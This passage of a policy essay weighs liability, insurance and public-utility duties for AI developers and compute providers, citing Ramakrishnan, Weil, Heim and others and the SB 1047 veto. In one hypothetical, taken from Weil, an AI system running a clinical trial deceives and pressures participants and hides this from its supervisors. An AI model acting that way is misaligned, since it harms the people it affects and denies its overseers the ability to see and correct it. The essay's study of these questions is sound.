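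A frontier developer could hardly call serious misuse unforeseeable, because it is one of the main dangers developers have publicly promised to reduce. But judges limit this kind of liability by ruling that defendants in some categories of case owed no duty. They have held, for example, that car dealers need not check whether customers have valid driving licences. The commentary to section 19 also warns against routinely letting juries decide whether a shop should have screened its gun buyers. A developer sued over misuse would ask for a similar ruling.

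Strict liability is harder to extend to misuse. Courts have generally applied it to people who use dangerous things and refused to apply it to those who sell them. As Ramakrishnan points out, the commentary to section 20 attributes the danger of guns to "their improper use" rather than their sale. Under this reasoning, a company that supplies a model would not be strictly liable for what a hacker does with it.

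A company can be strictly liable for harm even when someone else's crime caused it. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives storehouse near Anchorage and blew it up to hide their theft. Alaska's Supreme Court held the companies storing the explosives strictly liable for the damage to nearby buildings, because a deliberate explosion was one of the dangers that made the storage hazardous. Those companies still had the explosives in storage when the crime took place, whereas a gun shop has already sold the gun.

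An AI developer that publishes an open-weight model has parted with it, like a shop that sells a dangerous product. A developer that runs the model on its own servers still has it and carries out each of a hacker's requests itself, so a victim's lawyer could argue that the developer is using the dangerous thing and not merely selling it. No court has settled this. If the argument succeeded, strict liability would fall on the developers with the most control over misuse and spare those that had given up control, which is the opposite of what most people worried about misuse would want.

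Kierans and colleagues describe nuclear law as making operators liable for harm that third parties cause if the operators failed to secure their plants adequately. They infer a broader rule, that AI companies should remain responsible for harm from their systems even when others misuse them. But the nuclear rule depends on inadequate security, which is a kind of fault. It is therefore a stronger reason to make a developer pay when thieves steal a poorly guarded model than when a customer gets past a well-designed safeguard by deception.

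Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, also does not cover deliberate misuse. It would let a victim recover damages from the developer if an AI system did something that would be a tort had a human done it. The victim would have to show that neither the user nor any company that modified the model had intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Weil's example is a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable business, and the agent begins stealing identities. If the user had asked it to steal them, the bill would not apply. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built a biological weapon with a modified version of one of its open models, but the liability would have to come from some other rule.

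### Benefits that developers cannot charge for

A legislature could ignore these doctrines and declare developers strictly liable for misuse, but Ramakrishnan argues that this would be a mistake. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to hack and empties someone's cryptocurrency wallet. Another model makes sending emails much quicker, and a criminal uses it to spread malware. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developers would have to pay for both crimes, although almost everyone would say they had done nothing wrong.

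His deeper objection is that an AI developer cannot charge for all the good its models do, so if it has to pay for all the harm, it will withdraw some functions that are worth having. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tool for finding software flaws is worth $50 million a year to the hospitals and businesses that use it, but they pay the developer only $5 million. Criminals also use the tool and do $10 million of extra damage a year, which no affordable precaution would reduce. The tool does far more good than harm, but a strictly liable developer would lose $5 million a year by offering it, and so would withdraw it. Under negligence, the developer would not have to pay for the damage, because releasing the tool was reasonable, so it would keep offering it.

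Weil answers that governments should reward beneficial AI with subsidies and prizes instead of letting developers pass their costs on to strangers. He also expects that liability would mostly push companies to adopt safety measures that cost them little. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the decision in the example. Even if the government gave the developer $100 million a year for research, the developer would still be $5 million better off without the tool. The government would have to subsidize that specific tool and do the same for countless other functions, which it is unlikely to do well.

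Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument about incentives, but under his solution the developer keeps the tool on the market and pays nothing, and the criminals' victims bear a $10 million loss so that other people can benefit. He deliberately concentrates on preventing harm and preserving benefits, and says less about what is fair between a developer and a victim. If people may impose risks only within a system that is fair to those who bear them, somebody owes the victims compensation even when the release was justified. A public fund could pay it without driving the tool off the market. Ramakrishnan sees a case for such a fund but regards it as a radical reform for legislatures, well beyond what a court could order.

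Supporters of strict liability can also retreat to a narrower rule that covers only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens, and leaves out ordinary ones, such as sending emails quickly. Ramakrishnan objects that there is no clear boundary between the two, especially in computer security. A model that can attack a power station unaided is dangerous, but it is hard to say whether a model that finds flaws in code, complicated or simple, is dangerous too. Judges would end up asking how much risk each ability creates and what justifies releasing it, as they already do in negligence cases. Defenders also need many of the same tools as attackers. The objection is weaker for abilities that could do great harm and have few legitimate uses, so strict liability for misuse is most defensible when the legislature names a short list of such abilities.

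### When the harm is more than the company can pay

Both forms of liability depend on the company being able to pay. Suppose there is a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that someone will use a developer's model to cause $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is

1/10,000 × $100 billion = $10 million a year

But if the company can pay only $20 billion before it goes bankrupt, its own expected cost under strict liability is

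1/10,000 × $20 billion = $2 million a year

The public bears the other $8 million. A $5 million safeguard that would remove the danger completely is therefore worth buying for society but not for the company.

Negligence does somewhat better, because a company that takes reasonable care can escape liability. A safeguard that costs $1.5 million a year and halves the chance of the disaster would prevent $5 million of expected harm, so a court should find the company negligent for leaving it out. Under strict liability, the safeguard would save the company only $1 million of its $2 million expected payment, so the company would not buy it. Under negligence, it would save the full $2 million, which is more than it costs. However, the company could never save more than $2 million a year by being careful, so it would still refuse the safeguard that costs $5 million.

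Ramakrishnan describes a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. One carries a 1 per cent risk of $1 trillion in damage. The other is more profitable but carries the same 1 per cent risk of $5 trillion in damage. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release, because either disaster would ruin it. He adds that a company already facing a ruinous judgment may take more risks, since only a very large gain could save it.

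This is a serious weakness if the greatest danger lies in rare disasters. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would not be feasible. He proposes making companies pay earlier, when something goes wrong on a small scale but could have been far worse. They would pay punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation.

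In Weil's example, an AI system running a clinical trial deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that releasing such a system carried a 0.2 per cent risk of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average, a sum nobody could have paid. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, so each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of $100,000 in compensation.

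Weil acknowledges that courts now reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct and resist awards many times larger than the compensation. In his example, the punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio would be constitutional, and a state legislature cannot change that by statute. The jury would also have to estimate the harm from a catastrophe that never happened. Weil answers that regulators have to make the same estimate with less information, because they act before any system has failed. That is true, but a tenfold error in a jury's estimate would change a single judgment by billions of dollars.

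The proposal works only if small failures come before large ones, but terrorists who use a model to make a pathogen might succeed at the first attempt. In the discussion of his online summary, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that companies might learn to prevent the small incidents that lead to punitive damages without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. He would have juries award the largest punitive damages for incidents where the measures that prevent the small harm also prevent the large one.

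### Compulsory insurance and the nuclear scheme

Weil also wants legislators to require developers to carry liability insurance, with more cover for models that have more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could not get insurance, or raise the money from its investors, could not release the model. If the company in the earlier calculation had to insure against the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be at least $10 million a year. If the insurer waived the premium for a company that bought the $5 million safeguard, the company would buy it. Weil accepts that this is partly a form of regulation, because the insurer would have to examine the model before any harm occurred.

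Insurers may be unable to estimate the risk, however. They usually set prices from records of past losses, and there are no such records for catastrophic misuse of AI. Ramakrishnan observes that general-purpose models make the risk even harder to estimate, because people can misuse them in so many ways. An insurer that could not estimate the risk might refuse to cover even a safe model, or charge so much that only the richest developers could afford it.

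The American nuclear industry faced this problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would not cover the worst possible accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Henson, who proposes a similar scheme for AI, describes its two layers of cover. Each operator must buy private insurance, and if an accident costs more than the policy covers, all the licensed operators contribute a share up to a fixed limit. After an accident that qualifies as an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", operators give up their usual legal defences, so victims need only prove that the accident caused their losses. In return, the law caps the industry's total liability.

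The scheme gets money to victims quickly, and the shared layer gives each company a reason to watch the others' safety. But as Kierans and colleagues note, the damage can exceed the liability cap. The two layers together held about $16 billion in 2024, less than a sixth of a $100 billion loss. The shared layer is also spread over more than 90 reactors, whereas there are only a handful of frontier developers. If six of them split a $100 billion loss, each would owe nearly $17 billion, and one attack could bankrupt several at once.

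Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI because its cap on liability leaves the worst losses with the public and would remove the developer's reason to care about them. He takes no position on whether the model suits nuclear power, but points out that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, whereas nobody knows how to make very capable AI systems safe. His objection is convincing if the aim is to prevent catastrophes, but for compensating victims, a capped fund that actually pays is better than an unlimited claim against a bankrupt company.

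### Testing and disclosure

Liability can also discourage companies from finding out what their systems do. Suppose a developer's tests show that a model gives useful help with making a pathogen, and someone later uses it that way. The test results will help the victims prove that the model could have caused the harm and that the developer knew of the danger. That knowledge can also lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan compares this with the litigation over toxic substances, in which manufacturers could have sound financial reasons not to study their own products. A developer can cite its testing as proof of care, but a jury may give more weight to what the tests found.

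He considers this especially worrying for frontier AI, because the people best able to investigate the dangers work for the companies that would be sued. Makers of drugs and cars have similar incentives, but regulators require them to test and report. When he wrote, AI developers faced much less regulation of that kind.

Strict liability would solve only part of the problem. Victims would no longer need to show that the developer was careless, so evidence of carelessness would hurt the developer less, although it could still lead to punitive damages. Most cases would depend on proof that the model caused the harm, and developers would have more reason to avoid creating that proof. A company that hosts its model keeps records that may show which customer planned an attack, but after an open-weight release, victims may never learn which model the attacker used. Under both strict liability and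 negligence, a developer can therefore make itself harder to sue by choosing the release that is harder to control, though under negligence a jury might find that choice unreasonable.

Courts can partly ease the victims' difficulty. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court held that when an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. Ramakrishnan expects judges to be similarly flexible in AI cases where the evidence of carelessness is strong. That would help a hospital only if it could show which model its attacker had used.

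Legislators could also penalize developers for failing to look for risks. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages when a developer harms someone without having taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, and personal liability for directors who failed to hire independent evaluators before a catastrophe. He doubts that even these would be enough. In 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* for building on tort law, because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared and detailed regulation seemed premature. By 2026 he thought that they were appearing, and that the law must require developers to investigate and reduce the risks and give independent parties the power to check. If every developer has to run the same tests and report the results, none can protect itself in court by choosing not to look for risks.

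## The case for public-service duties on those who own the infrastructure

People who want public-service duties worry mainly about dependence. They argue that when many people need something and only a few companies control it, those companies should have to supply it on fair terms. A developer could test every model and pay for all the harm its models caused, yet still leave a hospital or a small competitor unable to buy computing power at a reasonable price. The argument would hold even if nobody could misuse AI. It supports special duties for the owners of large computing infrastructure, but these duties grow with how much others depend on the owners, regardless of how much harm their systems could do.

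### Businesses affected with a public interest

American lawyers usually start with the U.S. Supreme Court's *Munn v. Illinois* (1877). Much of the Midwest's grain passed through Chicago, where nine firms controlled the fourteen large grain warehouses, or elevators, and agreed on their prices each year. Illinois set a maximum price for storage. Munn, who owned an elevator, argued that the state was depriving him of property without due process of law, but the Court ruled against him by seven votes to two.

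Chief Justice Morrison Waite borrowed his reasoning from Sir Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge. According to an encyclopedia entry, *Affected With a Public Interest*, Hale wrote that once an owner invited the public to use a wharf and its crane, they were no longer purely private and the charges had to be reasonable. Waite applied the same rule to any property its owner devotes to a use in which the public has an interest, though the owner can escape public control by giving up that use.

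Justice Stephen Field objected in dissent that the public has an interest in almost every business, so the rule had no limit. A year later Justice Joseph Bradley limited it by explaining *Munn* as a case about monopoly. In 1892 the U.S. Supreme Court relied on *Munn* to uphold New York's cap on elevator charges, five-eighths of a cent a bushel. In the 1920s judges struck down price controls on businesses they considered private, such as ticket brokers. The Court stopped trying to separate public businesses from private ones in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934), a case about the price of milk. Since then legislatures have been free to regulate prices in almost any industry if they have a reasonable purpose. Congress could probably regulate the price of computing power too, so the dispute is about whether it should, and monopoly is still a good place to start.

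Congress imposed public-service duties on railways in 1887 and extended them to telephones in 1910, while most states put electricity companies under similar rules. A company with these duties must serve anyone who makes a reasonable request and pays. Its prices must be reasonable, and it can't charge one customer more than another without a good reason. It must also keep the service running, and it often needs permission to close a line or leave a district.

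### Applying the tradition to AI

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides AI production into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. It found many companies selling applications but very few in the layers underneath. Nvidia designed between 80 and 95 per cent of the graphics chips used for AI. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made those chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, sold the machines for making the smallest ones. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated cloud computing.

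A company that controls a lower layer can use it to favour its own products in the layers above. A cloud provider that sells its own AI model could charge a rival developer more for chips or make it wait longer for them. The rival could sue under antitrust law, but Narechania and Sitaraman expect such cases to take years and to address one company at a time. American judges are also reluctant to make companies do business with their competitors. The essential-facilities doctrine lets a court order a monopolist to share something that rivals cannot feasibly build for themselves, but the Supreme Court has never adopted the doctrine and expressed doubts about it in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004).

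Supporters of public-service duties prefer rules that apply in advance. The strictest is structural separation, which bars a company from a second line of business. The Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped railways from carrying the goods of companies in which they had a stake, so that they had no reason to favour some shippers over others. Under a similar rule, a cloud company could not own AI models. A milder rule would let it own them but require it to offer rival developers the same prices and access as its own staff. That is harder to enforce, because an inspector has to compare how a company treats its competitors with how it treats itself. Governments could also sell computing power themselves, or require cloud companies to make it easy for customers to switch providers.

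The history of the American telephone system is some evidence for separation. Lawrence, in *Can Telecommunications Regulation Inform Emerging Regulatory Approaches To Generative AI?*, describes how AT&T owned both most local telephone companies and Western Electric, which made the equipment. In 1982 the local companies bought 92 per cent of their equipment from Western Electric. By 1986, after the government had separated them from AT&T, that share had fallen to 58 per cent, and patenting in the industry had risen. Lawrence, a former policy director of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, also cautions that high costs alone don't make an industry a natural monopoly. Building a mobile network costs billions of dollars, yet the United States has three large competing national networks. If several more companies entered the cloud market, the case for treating it as a utility would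 weaken.

### The cloud as a utility

Nie, Skeadas and colleagues (2025), in *Why The Cloud Should Be a Public Utility*, propose the most extensive duties for cloud companies. They report that three companies control nearly two-thirds of the world's cloud infrastructure, give large customers steep discounts, and have made largely secret deals to supply OpenAI and Anthropic with computing power. They compare this with the railways that secretly refunded Standard Oil up to half of what it paid while farmers paid full price. They want state utility commissions to make cloud companies publish their prices, treat customers equally and let them switch providers easily. They think such rules suit the cloud better than search engines or social media because a company can meter computing power and sell the same service to everyone.

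Discounts are weak evidence of abuse, since electricity companies also charge factories less per unit than households when factories are cheaper to supply. An exclusive deal that keeps chips from a competitor is a more serious complaint. But a commission could address many such complaints by requiring published and equal prices, without deciding what the price should be.

Setting the price would be much harder. Utility regulators commonly allow a company to collect yearly revenue of

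R = O + D + r × B

Here O is the cost of operation, D is depreciation, meaning the part of the investment that wears out that year, B is the value of the investment still in use, and r is the rate of return the regulator allows. Epoch AI's figures for a one-gigawatt AI data centre are $38 billion to build and $0.9 billion a year to operate. If a commission allowed a return of 8 per cent and assumed that the investment would last six years, first-year revenue would be

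0.9 + 6.3 + 0.08 × 38 = $10.2 billion

If a commission assumed that today's AI chips would be worth running for four years, the figure would be $13.4 billion. Nobody knows how long they will be worth running, so the commission could easily get the price wrong by a third. Electricity regulators have an easier task because power lines last for decades.

The formula also encourages companies to overbuild. The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson pointed out in 1962 that a company that earns a return on everything it invests has a reason to invest more than it needs to. Anyone who thinks very large concentrations of compute are dangerous should therefore hesitate to guarantee their owners a profit on each addition.

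### Public money and public obligations

Another argument for public-service duties is that companies owe them in return for government support, whether or not they hold a monopoly. In November 2025 OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might guarantee the financing of AI infrastructure, then softened this after criticism. Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US telecommunications regulator, responded in Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) that any company that takes such support should have to offer its infrastructure on open and fair terms.

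Wheeler's example is the Pacific Railway Act of 1862, under which the government gave railway companies land and 30-year loans. The government secured low rates for its own freight but not for anyone else's. In towns with a single line, the railway charged farmers as much as it could, sometimes twice the rate per unit of weight on longer routes where railways competed. Congress did not prohibit unreasonable preferences until 1887.

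This argument is the easiest to defend against a company that objects to special duties, because the company can avoid them by raising its own money. For the same reason, it would not apply to a developer that never asked for help. The government could also attach other conditions to a guarantee, such as protecting models against theft, so the argument supports duties to prevent misuse as readily as duties to provide fair access.

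Wheeler is less convincing when he lists computing capacity among the things people can share without using them up. People can copy data endlessly, but a chip training one company's model cannot train another's at the same time. While chips are scarce, a duty to serve all comers would have to include a rule for deciding who waits.

Lawmakers have agreed more easily on a narrower duty for data centres as utility customers. The Ratepayer Protection Act passed the House of Representatives by 417 to 3 in September 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Jennifer McClellan Brings Data Center and Telecom Policy* (2026). The Act would require state regulators to consider making data centres of 100 megawatts or more pay the full extra cost of the power plants and lines that serve them.

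### A federal charter

In October 2026 Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state, proposed a legislative framework for a National AI Charter Act, which would require every AI company to hold a federal charter to do business in the United States. Her office's announcement, *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026), names national bank charters and the federal testing of nuclear materials as models for the proposal. She has not introduced a bill, and Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) notes that the framework does not define "AI company".

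Companies worth $1 billion or more would need Congress to approve their charters, and smaller ones would apply to a new federal authority. Every charter would need renewal after ten years. A company could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, and it could not run a search engine or a social network. Its board would include a technical safety specialist, a union representative and a public-interest advocate. High-risk systems would need testing in isolated government facilities and federal approval before release, so the framework is also a licensing proposal.

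Separating infrastructure from systems would be a very large change for Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which develop models and rent out the computers that run them. It would remove a cloud company's main reason to disadvantage rival developers. But Narechania and Sitaraman point out that a separated company can still choose its customers and charge what it likes, so they would combine separation with rules on equal treatment. Broadband Breakfast's account mentions bans on exclusive bundling deals, but not regulated prices or a duty to serve all customers.

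The board seats would give outsiders information that companies now keep to themselves. Three directors can demand test results and put objections on record. They can't stop a release if the other directors outvote them, so the approval requirement would probably do more to prevent misuse.

Jayapal describes that requirement very broadly. In The Capitol Forum's *AI Companies Should Need a Federal Charter to Operate* (2026), she writes that the charter would ban models with catastrophic risks, including any scenario in which AI could help build weapons of mass destruction or "facilitate crime". Read literally, the ban would cover every general-purpose model, since any of them could help with fraud. If the framework becomes a bill, it will need a test of marginal risk.

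### Compute providers as intermediaries

Other researchers want the owners of data centres to help governments watch what happens inside them. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, compare compute providers with airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse to board some of them, and with banks, which keep records and block illegal transfers. A provider would have four tasks:

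- securing its facilities, so that thieves cannot steal a model and attackers cannot shut down the services that depend on it
- keeping records of who used how much computing power
- verifying customers' identities and some of what they report about their work
- enforcing the rules in some cases, by refusing computing power to a developer that breaks them

A provider can do much of this with information it already collects for billing. At the peak speed assumed in the earlier examples, an H100 chip would need about 28 million hours to perform 10^26 operations, so a customer who has bought 10 million chip-hours cannot have trained a model above the American threshold. A customer who has bought 60 million may well have done so if all the chips worked on one model at half their peak speed. Heim and colleagues also think that providers can usually distinguish training from inference from how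 the hardware behaves, without reading the customer's code.

The method has two limits. A developer could buy 30 million hours from each of two providers, and neither would see a run above the threshold unless a government combined their records. Providers would also have to look at a customer's code and data to check which data it trained on or whether it ran a required safety test. Heim and colleagues hope that new techniques will let customers prove such facts without revealing anything else.

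More importantly, these duties are designed to find large training runs, and a criminal doesn't need one to misuse AI. He can send requests to someone else's model, or rent a few chips and run an open-weight model. Neither would stand out in a compute provider's billing records. The company that hosts the model and receives the requests has a better chance of noticing him, so a compute provider's duties can support a developer's but cannot replace them.

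Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, began to put some of these ideas into practice. It required the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report when one trained a highly capable model. Companies also had to report any cluster with a theoretical speed above 10^20 operations per second, roughly equal to 100,000 H100 chips. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the checks to domestic customers who train frontier models.

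President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The Commerce Department had published a draft identification rule a year earlier but had not finalized it. The department can still issue such a rule, because an order from Trump's first term, which the revocation left in place, directs it to require identity checks on foreign cloud customers. Until it does, providers have no specific federal duty to establish who is renting their chips, though American sanctions law gives them a strong reason to check.

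Structural separation could make such checks more reliable. A company that both trains the model and owns the data centre would be verifying its own reports. An independent owner would have less to hide, although it would still be reluctant to lose a customer that spends billions of dollars a year.

### Serving everyone and preventing misuse

Serving everyone has already conflicted with preventing misuse. Amazon cut off Parler, a social network, after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, saying that Parler could not effectively remove posts that encouraged violence. Nie and colleagues object that a private company was deciding which speech the public could hear, but someone worried about misuse could see a provider taking responsibility for what happened on its machines. Narechania and Sitaraman want cloud providers to serve all comers, but they also suggest that making providers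 liable for what customers do could force providers to screen them.

American railways show that a company can have both a duty to serve customers and a duty to prevent harm. They must carry chlorine for any shipper who makes a reasonable request, although a leak could kill many people. Union Pacific tried to avoid some long-distance shipments, and in 2009 the federal regulator ruled that it had to quote a price for them. The railway controls the danger by following detailed rules on tank cars and handling. But it is guarding against accidents while carrying chlorine for known companies with a lawful use for it, whereas an AI provider has to worry about misuse by its customers.

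Banks are a closer comparison. A 2014 EU directive gives anyone who lives legally in the Union the right to a basic payment account. The bank must refuse, however, if opening the account would break the rules against money laundering. It can therefore reject a customer who will not prove his identity, but not one who is simply poor. American banks have no general duty to serve, though they may not discriminate in lending on grounds such as race. They must also identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions.

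Banking also shows what happens when the duty to prevent misuse is much stronger than the duty to serve. Suppose, with invented figures, that a cloud company earns $1,000 a year from a small laboratory, and that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the laboratory is a front for criminals. If the fine for serving criminals is $20 million, the expected cost is

1/10,000 × $20 million = $2,000 a year

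The company would do better to refuse the laboratory, even though the laboratory is almost certainly honest. Banks have closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms for similar reasons. A legislature can reduce the problem by listing the checks a provider must make and shielding providers from fines if they make those checks properly. A provider would then have no reason to refuse a customer who passed.

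Pharmacies handle the conflict between serving the public and preventing misuse by treating products differently. Anyone can buy aspirin, but a customer who wants morphine needs a prescription. In Washington state, pharmacies must supply lawfully prescribed medicines without undue delay, and a federal appeals court upheld that rule in 2015 against a challenge from owners with religious objections to some contraceptives. A pharmacist may still refuse a prescription that looks forged, and federal law forbids knowingly filling one that has no legitimate medical purpose. Because a doctor decides who needs the drug, the pharmacist does not have to judge every customer alone.

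AI services could work in the same way. Ordinary functions would be open to everyone on equal terms, while a few dangerous ones, such as help with modifying viruses, would require proof of a legitimate use. Someone would have to do the doctor's job, perhaps a university biosafety committee or a body that accredits security researchers. This arrangement suits a developer that hosts its own model and can switch functions on for particular customers better than it suits a compute provider, which sells the same chip-hours whether the customer is designing a vaccine or a weapon. A compute provider can check little more than the customer's identity and the size of the job.

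Lawrence cites the telephone industry as evidence that open access and security are compatible. The three largest American mobile networks serve nearly anyone and together answer thousands of police requests a day, under statutes that specify when the police need a judge's approval. This seems a reasonable model for access to compute providers' records. It works less well for dangerous AI functions, because the police usually make requests after they suspect someone, whereas a developer may need to refuse help before a crime occurs. Lawrence acknowledges that telephone networks only carry messages, while an AI model produces the content.

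The two duties can therefore coexist if the law specifies the valid grounds for refusal. A provider should be free to reject a customer who fails an identity check, but not for competing with the provider's own products, and the customer should be able to appeal. Cases where the provider has a suspicion but no proof will remain difficult, as they are for banks.

### Whether the utility model is enough

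In *Public Utility for What?* (2026), the law professor Julie Cohen doubts that utility law can deal with some of the most serious problems in AI. She agrees that wider access to data centres and computing power is a good idea, but she objects that utility regulators have concentrated on who gets the service and at what price, and have mostly let companies decide how to build the system and what to put into it. For example, a commission could set fair electricity prices for decades while the power stations burned coal. Congress limited the pollution through a separate law, the Clean Air Act.

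Cohen's main concern is training data. Much of it comes from online platforms designed to hold people's attention and collect information about them. She argues that models trained on it reproduce the platforms' faults, including false statements and antisocial content. Giving more developers access to the same data at a fair price would spread those faults. She also warns against expanding access to computing power without considering how dependent everyone would become on a few enormous data centres.

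Her objection also applies to misuse, though that is not her main subject. Whether a model will help someone make a pathogen depends on what its developer trained it to do and which safeguards the developer added. A rule that every customer pays the same price does not change the training or the safeguards.

The proposals to regulate the cloud as a utility do not answer this objection, because they concern prices and access. The duties Heim and colleagues propose answer it only partly, because a provider cannot see what data its customers use. Jayapal's framework goes further and would restrict the use of surveillance data and copyrighted work and require government tests before release, though Cohen regards testing a finished model as an indirect way to deal with bad data. But those parts are ordinary safety and data regulation, which Congress could enact without treating anyone as a utility.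 A legislature can meet Cohen's doubts only by adding such rules, much as it added pollution limits to electricity regulation.

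## The case against special duties tied to compute

Opponents of special duties think AI developers should obey the rules that apply to every company, and that using a lot of compute gives lawmakers no reason to ask more of them. Few opponents reject all oversight. Some blame only the criminal for misuse. Others say that danger depends on how people use a system rather than on its size, and others doubt that any government can write good rules in time.

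### The criminal is to blame, not the toolmaker

The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave the best-known account of this idea in *Causation in the Law* (1959). They imagined a man who throws a lit cigarette into bracken and starts a small fire. If a breeze fans the flames and the forest burns down, the man caused the forest fire. But if the flames are about to die when a stranger deliberately pours petrol on them, the stranger caused the forest fire and the man with the cigarette did not. When someone's free, deliberate and informed act comes between an earlier act and the harm, we attribute the harm to that person and not to whoever acted earlier.

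A hacker who uses a model to break into a hospital's network fits the principle well, because he acts freely, knows what he is doing and intends the harm. The developer did less than the man with the cigarette, since it supplied a tool that nearly all its customers use innocently. A developer cannot rely on the principle when the harm comes from an accident or from a system acting on its own.

The policy researcher Dean Ball makes a related argument about lawsuits in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which compares AI with railways, electricity and the telephone. A fraudster's victims cannot sue the phone company, and nobody would think of suing a power company because a customer misused electricity. Ball imagines a world of apes in which someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence to anyone who drinks it. If the seller had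 to pay for everything people later did with their intelligence, nobody would sell the water for long. Courts usually limit liability to harm that a defendant could foresee, but almost any human act is a foreseeable use of intelligence.

He adds that victims tend to sue whoever has the most money. In 2025 a Chinese start-up, Monica AI, released Manus, an agent that ran on models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If a business had used Manus in a way that injured someone, Anthropic would have been the easiest company to sue, even if it had contributed little to the harm.

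The law often gives people duties to guard against other people's crimes, such as a landlord's duty to fix a broken lock. Hart and Honoré accepted that someone who carelessly gives others an opportunity to do harm can be liable when it is the kind of opportunity people commonly exploit. Their principle of causation concerns who caused the harm, and it leaves open whether anyone else should have made the harm more difficult to carry out.

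Banks have a duty to guard against misuse of their services. In 2012 HSBC agreed to pay the American authorities $1.9 billion after drug traffickers had laundered at least $881 million through its accounts. Prosecutors could act because the bank had failed to carry out proper checks, even though they did not claim that it wanted to help the traffickers.

Sellers of chemicals that can be made into explosives have a similar duty in the EU. Since 2021, shops may not sell hydrogen peroxide stronger than 12 per cent to unlicensed members of the public. Anyone can still buy the weak solution used on cuts. Anyone can also buy acetone, the solvent in many nail-varnish removers, but shops must report purchases they find suspicious within 24 hours.

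A 2019 law requires even phone companies to help prevent fraud, by making American carriers use technology that checks whether a call really comes from the number it displays. Ball points out that governments regulate many platform industries heavily, and he says that statutes and regulation deal with the misuse of such technologies better than lawsuits do. He also thinks it would be unjust to leave the police, and so the taxpayer, to cope with all the misuse of AI. His comparison is therefore an argument against making developers pay damages, but it does not show that they should have no duty to take precautions.

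Whether a general-purpose model is more like strong peroxide or more like a computer depends partly on who runs it. A laptop maker learns nothing about what its customers do, and it could hardly build a laptop that people can use to write letters but not malicious software. A developer that hosts its own model receives each request in plain words, so it can sometimes recognise a dangerous one and refuse it. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, its developer sees no more of what they do than a laptop maker would, although it did choose what to teach the model and whether to publish it.

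The size of the user base matters too. Suppose one user in ten million wants to make a weapon. A service with 500 million users would then have 50 such users. Each would be acting freely, but the developer could be nearly certain that they existed.

Pharmacy-style rules for AI would restrict only a few dangerous functions, much as the rules on explosives restrict only a short list of substances above stated concentrations. But a shopkeeper can read the concentration on the bottle, while a developer may be unable to tell a legitimate security test from the first step of an attack.

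However, the duties of banks and chemical sellers apply to companies of any size. A corner shop that sells strong peroxide must obey the same rule as a national chain. The rules for banks and chemical sellers show that suppliers are sometimes responsible for preventing misuse, but they do not show that this duty should depend on compute.

### Danger depends on use and setting

Governor Newsom objected to a rule based on size when he vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The final bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP of compute costing more than $100 million. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes the duties it would have imposed. Developers would have had to submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", meaning certain events that cause mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage.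 They would also have been legally required to take reasonable care to avoid such harms, and the state's attorney general could have sued them for damages if they failed.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave three main reasons for vetoing the bill. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. It also took no account of whether a system operated in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, so it would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system. Finally, it was not based on an empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

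If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, legislators have a reason to cover small models too rather than exempt large ones. Newsom's point about high-risk settings makes sense for a system that reads X-rays or decides who gets a loan. It makes less sense for the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent, because someone who wants to make a pathogen can use an ordinary chatbot at home, which regulators would not class as a high-risk setting. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who was sorry to see the bill fail, also thought the veto message made the bill's demands sound heavier than they were. By his account, a developer mostly had to write a safety policy, disclose it and follow it.

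Newsom wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that it should adopt safety protocols, so he was not claiming that developers owe the public nothing special. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53 (California Governor's Office, 2025), which uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP but mainly requires disclosure.

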